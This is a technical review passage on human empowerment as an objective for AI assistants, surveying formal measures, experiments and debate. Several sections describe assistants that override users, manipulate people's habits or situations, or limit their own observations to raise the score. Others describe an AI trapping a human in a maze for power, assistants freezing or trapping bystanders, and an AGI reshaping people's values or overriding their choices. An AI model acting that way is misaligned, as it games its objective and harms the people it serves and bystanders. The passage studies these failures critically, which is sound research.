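If the doors work and the board is frozen, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or wait throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. She can now attain every goal with certainty, and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals, but a robot that maximised her empowerment would still lock the doors.

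The board also has higher empowerment under the 2005 formula, which uses only the final state rather than the whole course of events. Three steps at the board can produce 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 patterns, or 6 bits, while the doors lead to five final positions, or 2.32 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board has the higher empowerment whenever there are more toggles than goals. The gap grows without limit as toggles and steps are added.

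The example depends on a list of goals that leaves out the toggles. If the toggles switched lamps that she cared about, the list would be wrong, and individual power would favour open doors to rooms she had no use for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reply that human goals are few and coarse compared with everything a person could influence. For instance, we care whether a room is clean, not where each grain of dust lies. This claim about people is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

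### Swapped goals

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee delivers the right drink 90 per cent of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. An observer who sees a drink knows what the customer wanted. An observer who sees nothing, which happens 10 per cent of the time, still has 1 bit of uncertainty, so goal revelation is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits.

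Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. A customer who presses the button for the drink she wants now never gets it, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits (with ζ = 1) to 0. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the customer's goal from the drink. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits.

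Her chance of success falls to 0 only because the model assumes she keeps pressing the same buttons. If she knew about the swap, she would press the other button and succeed 90 per cent of the time, so her individual power would be the same as before. Individual power therefore depends on the model of her behaviour, and it would not change after the swap if that model assumed she always acted optimally.

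### How often the measures agree

The counterexamples are built to make the measures disagree as much as possible. To compare the measures in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, the person always took the best action for her goal, and ζ was 1.

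The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average goal revelation was 0.497 bits. The average floor was 0.274 bits, a little over half of the average goal revelation. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, about twice the average empowerment. In a third of the states, at least two goals called for the same action. On average, this overlap hid 0.14 bits of information about the goal, while noise in the outcomes hid 1.69 bits.

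| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% of environments |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% of environments |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not given |

The rank correlation is Kendall's, the share of pairs of states that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.75 means they agree on about 88 per cent of pairs, and 0.58 means about 79 per cent. The floor rises with individual power in these environments, so the two rank states in the same order.

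Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip. This understates the agreement, since two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same best state only 2 per cent of the time. When the measures disagreed, the best state by one measure usually ranked only slightly lower by another. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

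The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was lower in larger environments, falling from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation also excluded both causes of failure in the counterexamples, because every outcome was a goal and no goals were swapped. It therefore doesn't indicate how well empowerment would do where people can influence many things they don't care about.

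### The list of goals and the model of behaviour

Unlike empowerment, individual power requires a list of goals and a model of how the person would act if she had each one.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, because some goals may have many more variants than others or be much broader. Someone who wanted a machine to favour tea could list tea in a red cup, tea in a blue cup and so on. To avoid this, they consider replacing the list with every possible state, at least in worlds where no two courses of events lead to the same state. But the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Suppose each state also records whether a coin in the next room landed heads or tails. Every outcome splits into two halves that the person can't choose between, and with ζ = 2 her individual power falls by 1 bit, although nothing that concerns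 her has changed. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had rejected single states as goals partly because the results would not hold up well in a more detailed model.

Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as never entering a room. To represent them, either each state must include the history that led to it, or the goal must be defined as a set of courses of events, as in the preprint by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Their lower bound also requires that no course of events satisfies two goals, so they count only the first goal reached. They derive another lower bound for overlapping goals, and this bound can be estimated from records of people's interactions with a system.

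The model of behaviour may be harder to supply than the list. In Heitzig and Potham's sketch, a person acts partly from habit and partly by deliberate but fallible choice. The model needs a description of her habits, the share of her behaviour that they govern, a measure of how reliably she chooses, and her beliefs about what other people will do. All of these may vary with the situation and the goal. The machine does not need information about which goals she actually has, but it has to predict how she would act for each goal she might have, including goals she has never pursued.

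The guarantees hold only for the person as modeled. If the model overstates a beginner's skill so that she can reach any arrangement of a Rubik's cube, and every arrangement is a listed goal, her individual power is about 65 bits, the same as her empowerment. Underestimating a person's skill can leave her with too few options. In the menu example with ζ = 2, eight options were best for someone nine times as likely to take the option she wanted as any other. If the model set this ratio at three, she would get only two options.

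## Human empowerment as an objective for an assistant

An assistant usually infers a person's goal from her actions and then helps her reach it. This fails if her real goal is not among those the assistant considers, if the assistant treats her mistakes as deliberate choices, or if she changes her mind. The assistant can instead raise her empowerment and let her choose the goal. If heavy boxes block a hallway, for example, the assistant would move the boxes instead of carrying her to the room it thinks she is heading for.

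An early version of this proposal used channel capacity. Later versions replaced it with quantities that are easier to compute, and the choice of quantity affects what the assistant does.

### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In 1942, Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws: don't harm people or let them come to harm, obey people unless this breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless this breaks either of the first two. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that such a robot would have to understand words like "harm", whose meaning people still dispute in court, and they replace each law with a channel capacity over a short series of actions.

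- **Human empowerment** runs from the person's actions to her own later sensor readings. A robot that keeps it high protects her and stays out of her way, which corresponds to the first law.
- **Transfer empowerment** runs from the person's actions to the robot's later sensor readings. It is high when the robot stays within her reach and responds to her predictably, which corresponds roughly to obedience.
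- **Robot empowerment** runs from the robot's actions to its own later readings, and keeping it high amounts to self-preservation.

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but does not affect the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, because she can then get past. The effect appears only when she is close enough to cross the beam within the time horizon. If the robot stands right next to her, it obstructs her and lowers her empowerment.

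Guckelsberger and colleagues used a weighted sum of similar capacities to control a player's companion in a dungeon game. When two enemies threatened them both, the companion first escaped death, then rescued the player, and then defended itself. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain for the robot can outweigh a loss for the person, whereas Asimov's laws always put people first.

Salge and Polani do not claim that the three capacities are a complete guide to ethical behaviour. The robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and its time horizon limits which benefits count. With a short horizon, for instance, the score would reflect the restrictions that environmental laws place on people now, but not the later damage those laws prevent.

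### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were, to their knowledge, the first to try the idea successfully with real users. (The title stands for Assistance via Empowerment.) They trained an assistant by trial and error with the reward

task reward + c × estimated human empowerment,

where c sets the weight of the second term. The task reward covers whatever does not depend on the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions.

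In their first test, blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a certain square on a grid. Only the assistant could move the blocks. To estimate the person's empowerment, they sampled 1,000 possible courses of events and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. Without noise, this equals the channel capacity if the sample includes every arrangement she can bring about. They also tried an estimate that takes less computation, the variance of the final positions.

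The table gives the results for a person who started in the centre with a block on each side. Each figure comes from 100 trials, and the number of steps is the average over the successful trials.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
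| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the logarithm of the count | 100% | 4.80 |
| Maximises the variance | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square that the person wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about her goal, and neither made progress. Maximising empowerment avoided this problem but took more steps. It was therefore better only when the assistant had a poor list of goals, and Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

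The second test was Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's commands. It couldn't see the flags, but its task reward depended on landing between them. For the empowerment term, Du and colleagues used the variance of the lander's position after ten random sequences of actions.

Variance can rank situations differently from capacity. Suppose a person can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line. If both are equally likely, the variance is 25 and she has 1 bit of empowerment. If she can instead reach every whole number from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood, her empowerment rises to 3.46 bits, but the variance falls to 10. Variance also rises when random gusts scatter the lander, even though gusts reduce control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes noise that is weak and similar everywhere.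 The player and the copilot also steer the same lander, so the estimate does not separate their influences.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, one trained with the empowerment term and one without. With the term, they landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds, compared with 17 per cent without it, and agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher on average (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the copilot made the lander more stable and left them less control of the side thrusters.

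The weight c had to be small, with 0.001 working best. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A lander on the ground can no longer go anywhere, so landing reduces the variance to zero, and only the task reward made the copilot land.

### Learning a person's influence from experience

Random sequences of actions become less informative as a world becomes more complicated, because few of them resemble anything a person would do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure how much the person's actual choices affect what follows. Their objective is

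E[ Σ γ^t I(Aₜ ; S⁺ | sₜ) ], summed over the time steps t.

Aₜ is the person's action at time t, S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ is a discount rate that also determines how far ahead S⁺ tends to be. This measure is effective empowerment because it uses the policy the person actually follows. It covers one action at a time instead of a whole sequence.

The method estimates empowerment by training neural networks to distinguish the state that followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. One network receives both the person's action and the assistant's, while another receives only the assistant's. The difference between their scores estimates how much the person's action changed the odds of that state, and the assistant receives this difference as its reward.

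Myers and colleagues regard the dependence on her policy as an advantage, because it directs help towards states she is likely to want. But it can also make the measure overlook options she rarely or never uses, as with the goalkeeper who always dives left. Suppose she has a drinks machine that works perfectly, and she chooses tea 99 times out of 100 and coffee once. Her empowerment is 1 bit, but her effective empowerment is 0.08 bits. If she always chose tea, an assistant that repaired a broken machine would not increase her effective empowerment at all.

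The same example contradicts the paper's geometric explanation of the objective, which equates mutual information with the distance from the average future to the most distant one she can produce. In the example, that distance is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The two are equal when the mutual information reaches the channel capacity, but not in general.

They also prove a link to reward. For a long enough horizon,

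average reward ≥ (e/β) √(effective empowerment),

where e ≈ 2.718 and β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. The proof assumes that the rewards she might care about are spread evenly over all states, and that she can eventually reach any state. The first assumption treats every state as equally worth wanting, which excludes cases like the board of toggles that no listed goal concerned. And the theorem guarantees only a minimum, so an assistant can raise effective empowerment without raising the reward itself.

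In the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as that of Du and colleagues but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate recorded players.

| Kitchen | New method | Inferred reward | Older method (variance) | Random assistant |
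|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred the reward did not clearly beat the random one in any of the kitchens, so the random assistant is the most useful comparison. The new method scored 21 to 40 per cent higher than random, but no real people took part. Myers and colleagues warn that the objective can conflict with what someone wants. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer options for their holidays, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one for that reason. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how helping a user can reduce a bystander's empowerment, so it also matters whose empowerment counts.

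### Completing the predictable text

Programmers using a language model to complete code often accept a long suggestion and then spend time correcting the one part the model guessed wrong. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write what the programmer would predictably write next and then stop. Their method, Empower, needs only finished programs, not ratings or accepted suggestions.

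1. Take a program and pick a random point in it.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that actually follows, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole stretch.
3. Find the longest stretch whose probability is still above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop.

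Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.30. Their joint probability falls from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.84 and then 0.25 as each token is added. With η = 0.32 the limit is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The model that estimates the probabilities is not given the problem that the program is meant to solve, so the text it rates as predictable would be predictable for many purposes.

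The effective empowerment of writing the next token is the mutual information between that token and the later text. It cannot exceed the token's entropy, so a predictable token gives the programmer little influence over what follows. Ellis and colleagues estimate this entropy from the one token the programmer actually wrote, as −log₂ of its probability. If the assistant writes the parts where the programmer has little influence, she reaches the next real decision sooner.

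This argument has some gaps. An estimate from a single token can be far too low. Suppose she writes one token 80 per cent of the time and otherwise one of sixteen equally likely others. The entropy is 1.52 bits, but when she writes the common token the estimate is only 0.32 bits. Such errors average out over many samples, but the method selects stretches for their low estimates, so it selects underestimates disproportionately often. The method also never calculates her empowerment after the suggestion. It stops where the next token is hard to predict, and that token might reflect an important design decision or just the name of a variable.

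Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces for training. A language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the "human" solutions. The same model then simulated the programmer on 554 newer contest problems, where it could accept or reject each suggestion and add up to ten tokens of its own per turn. They compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained on fixed or random lengths of the same text.

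With Empower, the simulated programmer solved the most problems on the first attempt with all three assistant models. On average, its success rate was 192 per cent higher than with an assistant trained on the same text without Empower's stopping rule. Empower also did best on a score that gives each correct program

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

points and each incorrect one none. A correct program that required reading 200 tokens and writing 300 scores 0.84. These results held when a different language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played the programmer, so they do not depend entirely on having the same model write the training text and play the user.

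The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 (78%) | 4 (22%) |
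| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower, and at least that many would be unlikely to choose it if they were choosing at random (p = 0.015). Eleven participants found its suggestions more relevant, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The acceptance rates imply that participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so most preferred the assistant that gave them less text.

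It is unclear how much of this preference was due to stopping at decisions and how much to shorter and less frequent suggestions, because the study with people, unlike the simulated comparison, did not include assistants trained to be brief. The study also used η = 4, following a pilot, so a suggestion could continue until its probability fell to about 6 per cent, a much looser standard of predictability than the 80 per cent used in the simulations. With this setting, the assistant in the four-token example would have learned to write the fourth token too.

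People's preference for an assistant is also weak evidence that it leaves them in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a reason to train assistants without relying on short-term ratings, as Empower does, but it also limits what we can conclude from a preference after 15 minutes.

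### Cannell's case for empowering everyone

These experiments concern a person with a short task, but Jacob Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that human empowerment would also be a suitable objective for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most tasks. His argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that more health, knowledge, wealth and influence will help people whatever they want in the distant future. He also thinks evolution gave us drives such as curiosity, fun and the pursuit of status because they serve empowerment. He concludes that an AGI would not need a detailed model of human values. It would predict the future as a selfish system does, but choose its actions to increase our empowerment instead of its own.

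He adds that uncertainty favours this objective, because values change over time and errors in a model of them grow, while power remains useful for almost any values people may come to have. In the comments below the essay, he claims that as the weight given to future rewards approaches the weight given to present ones, a plan that maximises power converges to one that maximises what the person truly values.

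The limit is doubtful because power has value only if someone eventually uses it. Suppose a woman has £1,000 in a fund that doubles every year, and at any time in the next ten years she can spend the money on something she values in proportion to its price. Her best plan is to wait ten years and spend £1,024,000. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would also advise her to wait, but it would then advise against spending the money, because money keeps more options open than anything she could buy with it. If she followed that advice, she would never get the things that made the money worth having.

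Several commenters made this objection. One compared the copilot that would not land with choices in which people deliberately give up options, such as taking a submarine trip or being tied to a tree in a protest. Cannell accepts that empowerment always favours the long term and proposes using learned human values for short-term wishes, which is why his title includes "almost". Learning those values requires the inference that the proposal was meant to avoid, though he expects short-term wishes to be easier to learn than long-term ones. He attributes the copilot's hovering to a horizon that was too short. If the lander could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve more options.

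Another objection is that empowerment includes power people cannot direct or might misuse by accident. A commenter imagined a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The channel capacity from her actions to the future would be enormous, but she could not choose an outcome. She might also prefer less power, so that a typing error could not destroy the sun. Cannell partly anticipates this in the essay, noting that each of us could, in principle, type a sequence of characters that would give us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Cannell concludes that a realistic measure must account for what a person can work out. Such a measure would deal with the encrypted controls, but it would not give a person credit for limiting her own power.

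The most serious disagreement is about changes to the person. Charlie Steiner compared a person's values to water that flows downhill into a pond or a distant ocean, and objected that too many rivers lead to the ocean. An assistant that only maximised someone's power would do best by turning her into someone who wants nothing but power, whatever she had valued before. A second commenter asked how the formula would distinguish an AGI that spends Monday gathering resources for her from one that spends Monday making her more power-hungry, if both leave her equally powerful from Tuesday onwards.

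Cannell replies that a system more capable than people would find it more effective to create wealth itself than to brainwash them into doing so. The system would also have to preserve a person's identity, since her empowerment is defined only if she still exists. Steiner answers that this is only a constraint, so the system could still remove everything about her that the test of identity does not cover. Cannell concedes that maximising empowerment alone might eventually strip away some human values, though not most of them. Cannell expects competition to push future people in the same direction anyway, but that prediction does not give an assistant a reason to change people's values.

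The commenter JenniferRM asked what such a system would do if, after centuries of good life, she decided to die. Cannell said a system devoted only to her empowerment would oppose her giving up, and that any ideally aligned system would prevent suicide too, because most versions of a person would want it prevented. Another commenter objected that several countries permit euthanasia. JenniferRM proposed that an AGI should offer help and act only with permission. This rule protects a person's decision to give up options, which a system that maximises those options cannot do.

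### Forecasting the user's situations

An assistant that prepares help in advance has to predict where the person will need it. As with the key and the boat, the best choice depends on p(c), the probability of each situation c.

For example, suppose an assistant can buy a woman ingredients for eight dishes that need an oven or for four that need only a hob, and she will cook one of them. The hob always works, so the hob ingredients give her 2 bits of empowerment. The oven ingredients give her 3 bits if the oven works and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant believes the oven works 90 per cent of the time, it will expect 2.7 bits from the oven ingredients and buy those. If the oven in fact works half the time, she gets 1.5 bits on average, less than the hob ingredients would have given her.

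The robot that blocked the laser had to predict much less, because it responded to a person already standing beside the beam. Myers and colleagues let the assistant learn from the situations that arise while it works with a person, which helps only while that person keeps meeting similar situations. In Empower, the language model makes the forecast, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that everyday code may require a better forecast than contest problems do.

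An assistant that avoids naming a goal can also still rely on assumptions about what a person wants when it forecasts the situations she will be in. Whether the oven matters, for example, depends on whether she will cook at home, which depends on her plans.

A longer horizon does not remove this dependence. Suppose a woman has eight options at home and wants to visit her sister in a village where she will have two. If the horizon is shorter than the visit, an assistant that maximises her empowerment will try to keep her at home. If the horizon is long enough for her to reach every place from either starting point, home and village score the same, and the assistant has no reason to help her travel. Her wish to see her sister does not affect the score in either case.

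Short horizons can make an assistant obstructive in another way. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant was meant to help another agent in a maze, without information about that agent's reward. With a long horizon, the assistant moved aside so that the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a short horizon, it blocked the entrance because the tunnel offered few options.

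### When the assistant influences the forecast

An assistant can change p(c) as well as the person's options in each situation. Suppose a woman spends half her evenings cooking, where she has eight options with the assistant's help, and half repairing old radios, where she has two. Her average empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant arranges food deliveries and reminders so that she cooks every evening, the average rises to 3 bits, although she has no more options in either situation. Averaging empowerment over situations therefore gives the assistant probabilities to influence, even though empowerment itself contains no probabilities of goals that it could manipulate.

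Effective empowerment can also rise when only the person's habits change. If an assistant persuaded the woman at the drinks machine to choose tea and coffee equally often, her effective empowerment would rise from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, even though the machine would still offer the same two drinks. Myers and colleagues also mention the risk that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could raise its measured score without helping.

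One remedy is to weight each situation by how often the person would have been in it without the assistant. The woman with the radios then scores 2 bits on average, however many evenings the assistant persuades her to cook. But this rule can also give no credit for real help. Suppose a wheelchair user has 1 bit of empowerment at home, and a ramp would let her spend half her days in a library where she has 4 bits. Weighted by where she would then spend her time, her average would rise to 2.5 bits. Under the weights from her life without the ramp, the library has zero weight, so the ramp raises her average only if the horizon is long enough for her to reach the library from home. To credit the ramp and not the food deliveries, the assistant would need evidence that the wheelchair user wants to be in the library and that the other woman does not want to give up her radios.

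## How other agents change a person's empowerment

Where a person's actions lead depends partly on what the agents around her do, whether they are assistants, neighbours or passers-by. If another agent takes action b with probability π(b | a) when she takes action a, her channel is

p(s | a) = Σ π(b | a) p(s | a, b), summed over the other agent's actions.

Suppose a woman sets a lamp with a working switch, and a robot then decides whether to toggle it. If the robot leaves the lamp alone, her empowerment is 1 bit. If it toggles the lamp one time in five, her empowerment is 0.28 bits, the same as with the faulty relay. If it tosses a coin to decide each time, or always turns the lamp off, her empowerment is 0 bits. The room and the actions available to her are the same in every case.

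Other agents can also increase a person's empowerment. A robot that brings whichever of four drinks she asks for gives her 2 bits of empowerment, while one that always brings tea gives her none. A figure for one person's empowerment therefore means little without the policies assumed for the other agents.

### Two neighbours and one passage

Suppose Ann and Ben live at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one person. Every morning, each of them either stays at home or sets out for the other end. If only one sets out, that person gets through. If both do, they meet in the middle and have to turn back. Ann's empowerment, measured by where she ends up, therefore depends on how often Ben sets out.

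| How often Ben sets out | Ann can't see what he is doing | Ann sees it before she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half the time, at random | 0.32 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Always | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The middle row has the same values as the houses where half the fuses are blown, because Ben's choice is a context that Ann may or may not know. If they agree to use the passage on alternate mornings, each has 1 bit of empowerment on half the mornings and averages 0.5 bits without having to look.

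If both always stay at home, the calculation gives each of them 1 bit of empowerment, since each could cross while the other stayed at home. But they couldn't both cross on the same morning, so together they can produce only three outcomes (Ann across, Ben across, or both at home). That is 1.58 bits, less than the 2 bits their separate figures add up to.

The passage also creates a conflict between people who want nothing from each other. If Ann acted to maximise her empowerment, she would try to keep Ben at home even if she did not plan to cross.

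### Groups that seek empowerment

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calculates all agents' empowerment jointly. It treats each agent's actions as a signal received in that agent's later sensor reading, and the other agents' actions as noise. The method finds the action probabilities that maximize one agent's empowerment while holding the other agents' probabilities fixed, then moves on to the next agent, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own probabilities.

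For the passage, this procedure gives Ann and Ben each a probability of about 41 per cent of setting out on any given morning, and each has 0.40 bits of empowerment. As with a single agent, these probabilities are used only to calculate empowerment.

For continuous systems, the paper uses Tiomkin and colleagues' single-agent approximation for small actions and Gaussian noise. Each agent acts to raise either its own empowerment (an egoistic policy) or that of another chosen agent (an altruistic one). When it picks an action, it assumes the others do nothing during that step.

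The first simulation linked the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each pendulum sensed only its own angle. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to stand upright and hold the other down. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated its partner. When the right pendulum was altruistic towards the left one, the left one could stand up even with motors that were too weak under egoistic control.

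The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to align with their neighbours. When they followed only this tendency, they soon all headed the same way, and their average empowerment fell. When they were egoistic, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and their average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 where all the other agents were altruistic towards one leader, they aligned with one another and the leader moved against their direction.

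In 2019, Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner simulated agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach, an objective closely related to empowerment. Those agents formed a single cohesive flock, so the two opposing streams can't be a general consequence of keeping one's options open. The agents that formed the streams sensed only their own headings, which probably matters a great deal.

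### Unrelated goals in a maze

POWER measures an optimal agent's average success over many possible goals. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) extended it to a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze of 31 cells. They drew the two agents' reward functions independently, so the goals were unrelated. The human first learned the best policy for each of its reward functions while the AI moved at random. The AI then learned the best response to each human policy, and the human never adapted to the AI.

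Across the 961 pairs of positions, the human's POWER tended to be low where the AI's was high. With a discount rate of 0.01, which gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step, the human had the most POWER when it was at a junction and the AI was in a dead end. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. Two agents with identical goals have no such conflict, because their POWER rises and falls together.

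In these runs, the agents could share a cell. Forbidding this reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because each lost options when it stood next to the other, so both did better apart. It increased conflict between far-sighted agents, which had a discount rate of 0.99. The AI then had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor.

The set-up favours conflict in two ways. The human cannot respond to the AI's policy. The simulation also draws a separate reward for every pair of positions, so each agent's reward depends on where the other stands even when neither can get in the way. Harris says the conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They fit the passage example, where one person's freedom worked against the other even though their plans were unrelated.

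### What a bystander loses

An assistant that serves one person can create the same kind of conflict with somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this on five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. Boxes block the way, and only the assistant can move them. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal square, score a point on arrival and get a new goal. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective took the bystander into account.

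The bystander's loss is

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over a run, with later steps discounted. The reference assistant acts at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Helps with user's goal |
|---|---|---|
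| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. The researchers suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move randomly when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

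In the layouts with the largest losses, one assistant, which could only push boxes, stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. This last case counts as a loss only because the assistant is compared with a random one, which sometimes moves the box by accident. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the bystander in the corner. The percentages therefore include both harm the assistant caused and help it didn't give.

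The percentages are also hard to interpret as rates of serious harm because the definition counts a loss of any size. An assistant whose side effects were helpful as often as harmful would therefore score about 50 per cent. The program that generated the layouts put the user where boxes could trap it, so the layouts represent situations where the user needs help, not shared spaces in general.

The measurement also leaves out much of the assistant's behaviour. It estimates how much the bystander's next move affects its position three steps later if everyone, including the assistant, moves at random from then on. The assistant's policy therefore affects the estimate only through the positions and obstacles it has already produced. In the passage example, Ann has no empowerment if Ben always sets out, but the same method would treat him as if he tossed a coin and would give her about 0.31 bits.

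The paper proves that the bystander loses overall if the assistant favours the user over the bystander often enough that the bystander's losses exceed any gains elsewhere. This is close to the definition of a net loss, so the evidence that such losses are common has to come from the simulations.

As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which an agent had to fetch a key before its goal counted. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the user less. The joint objective also requires a model of what every bystander can do.

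### Giving more weight to people with little power

A plain sum ignores who has the bits. It would take a bystander's only bit to give 1.1 more to a user who already has five. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's individual power, the measure based on the goals each person can attain, so that bits count for more when a person has few of them. Their present aggregate power is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s, h)), summed over the people h,

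where I(s, h) is the individual power of person h and ξ, which is above 0, sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. The table uses two people and ξ = 1.

| Individual power | P |
|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 1 bit and 1 bit | 0 |
| 10 bits and 0 bits | just below 0 |
| 2 bits and 0 bits | −0.32 |

The formula follows from axioms, most of which resemble those for individual power. P depends only on how much power people have, not on who has it, and it rises with each person's power. People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect how the two compare. Delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't change the comparison either.

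Two further axioms matter more. Under the first, adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, which puts the focus on people who lack power. Under the second, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Heitzig and Potham show that the second axiom can be replaced by a limit on trade-offs, under which some losses to one of two equally powerful people outweigh any gain to the other.

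The result keeps a person's last bit of empowerment from being traded for gains to a limited number of others. If everyone concerned has 1 bit, no gains to k others can make up for taking one person's bit when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one other person when ξ = 1 and 15 when ξ = 4.

### Time, risk and soft maximisation

Long-term aggregate power extends P to the future:

L(s) = −log₂ E[ (Σ γ^t 2^(−η P(sₜ)))^ρ ], summed over the steps t from now on.

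E averages over the possible courses of events, and γ is the robot's discount rate. A higher η penalises swings in power over time more strongly, and a higher ρ does the same for uncertainty. Suppose only one person and one moment count, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. If the person is certain to have 2 bits, L is 2. If she has equal chances of 0 and 4 bits, L is 0.91.

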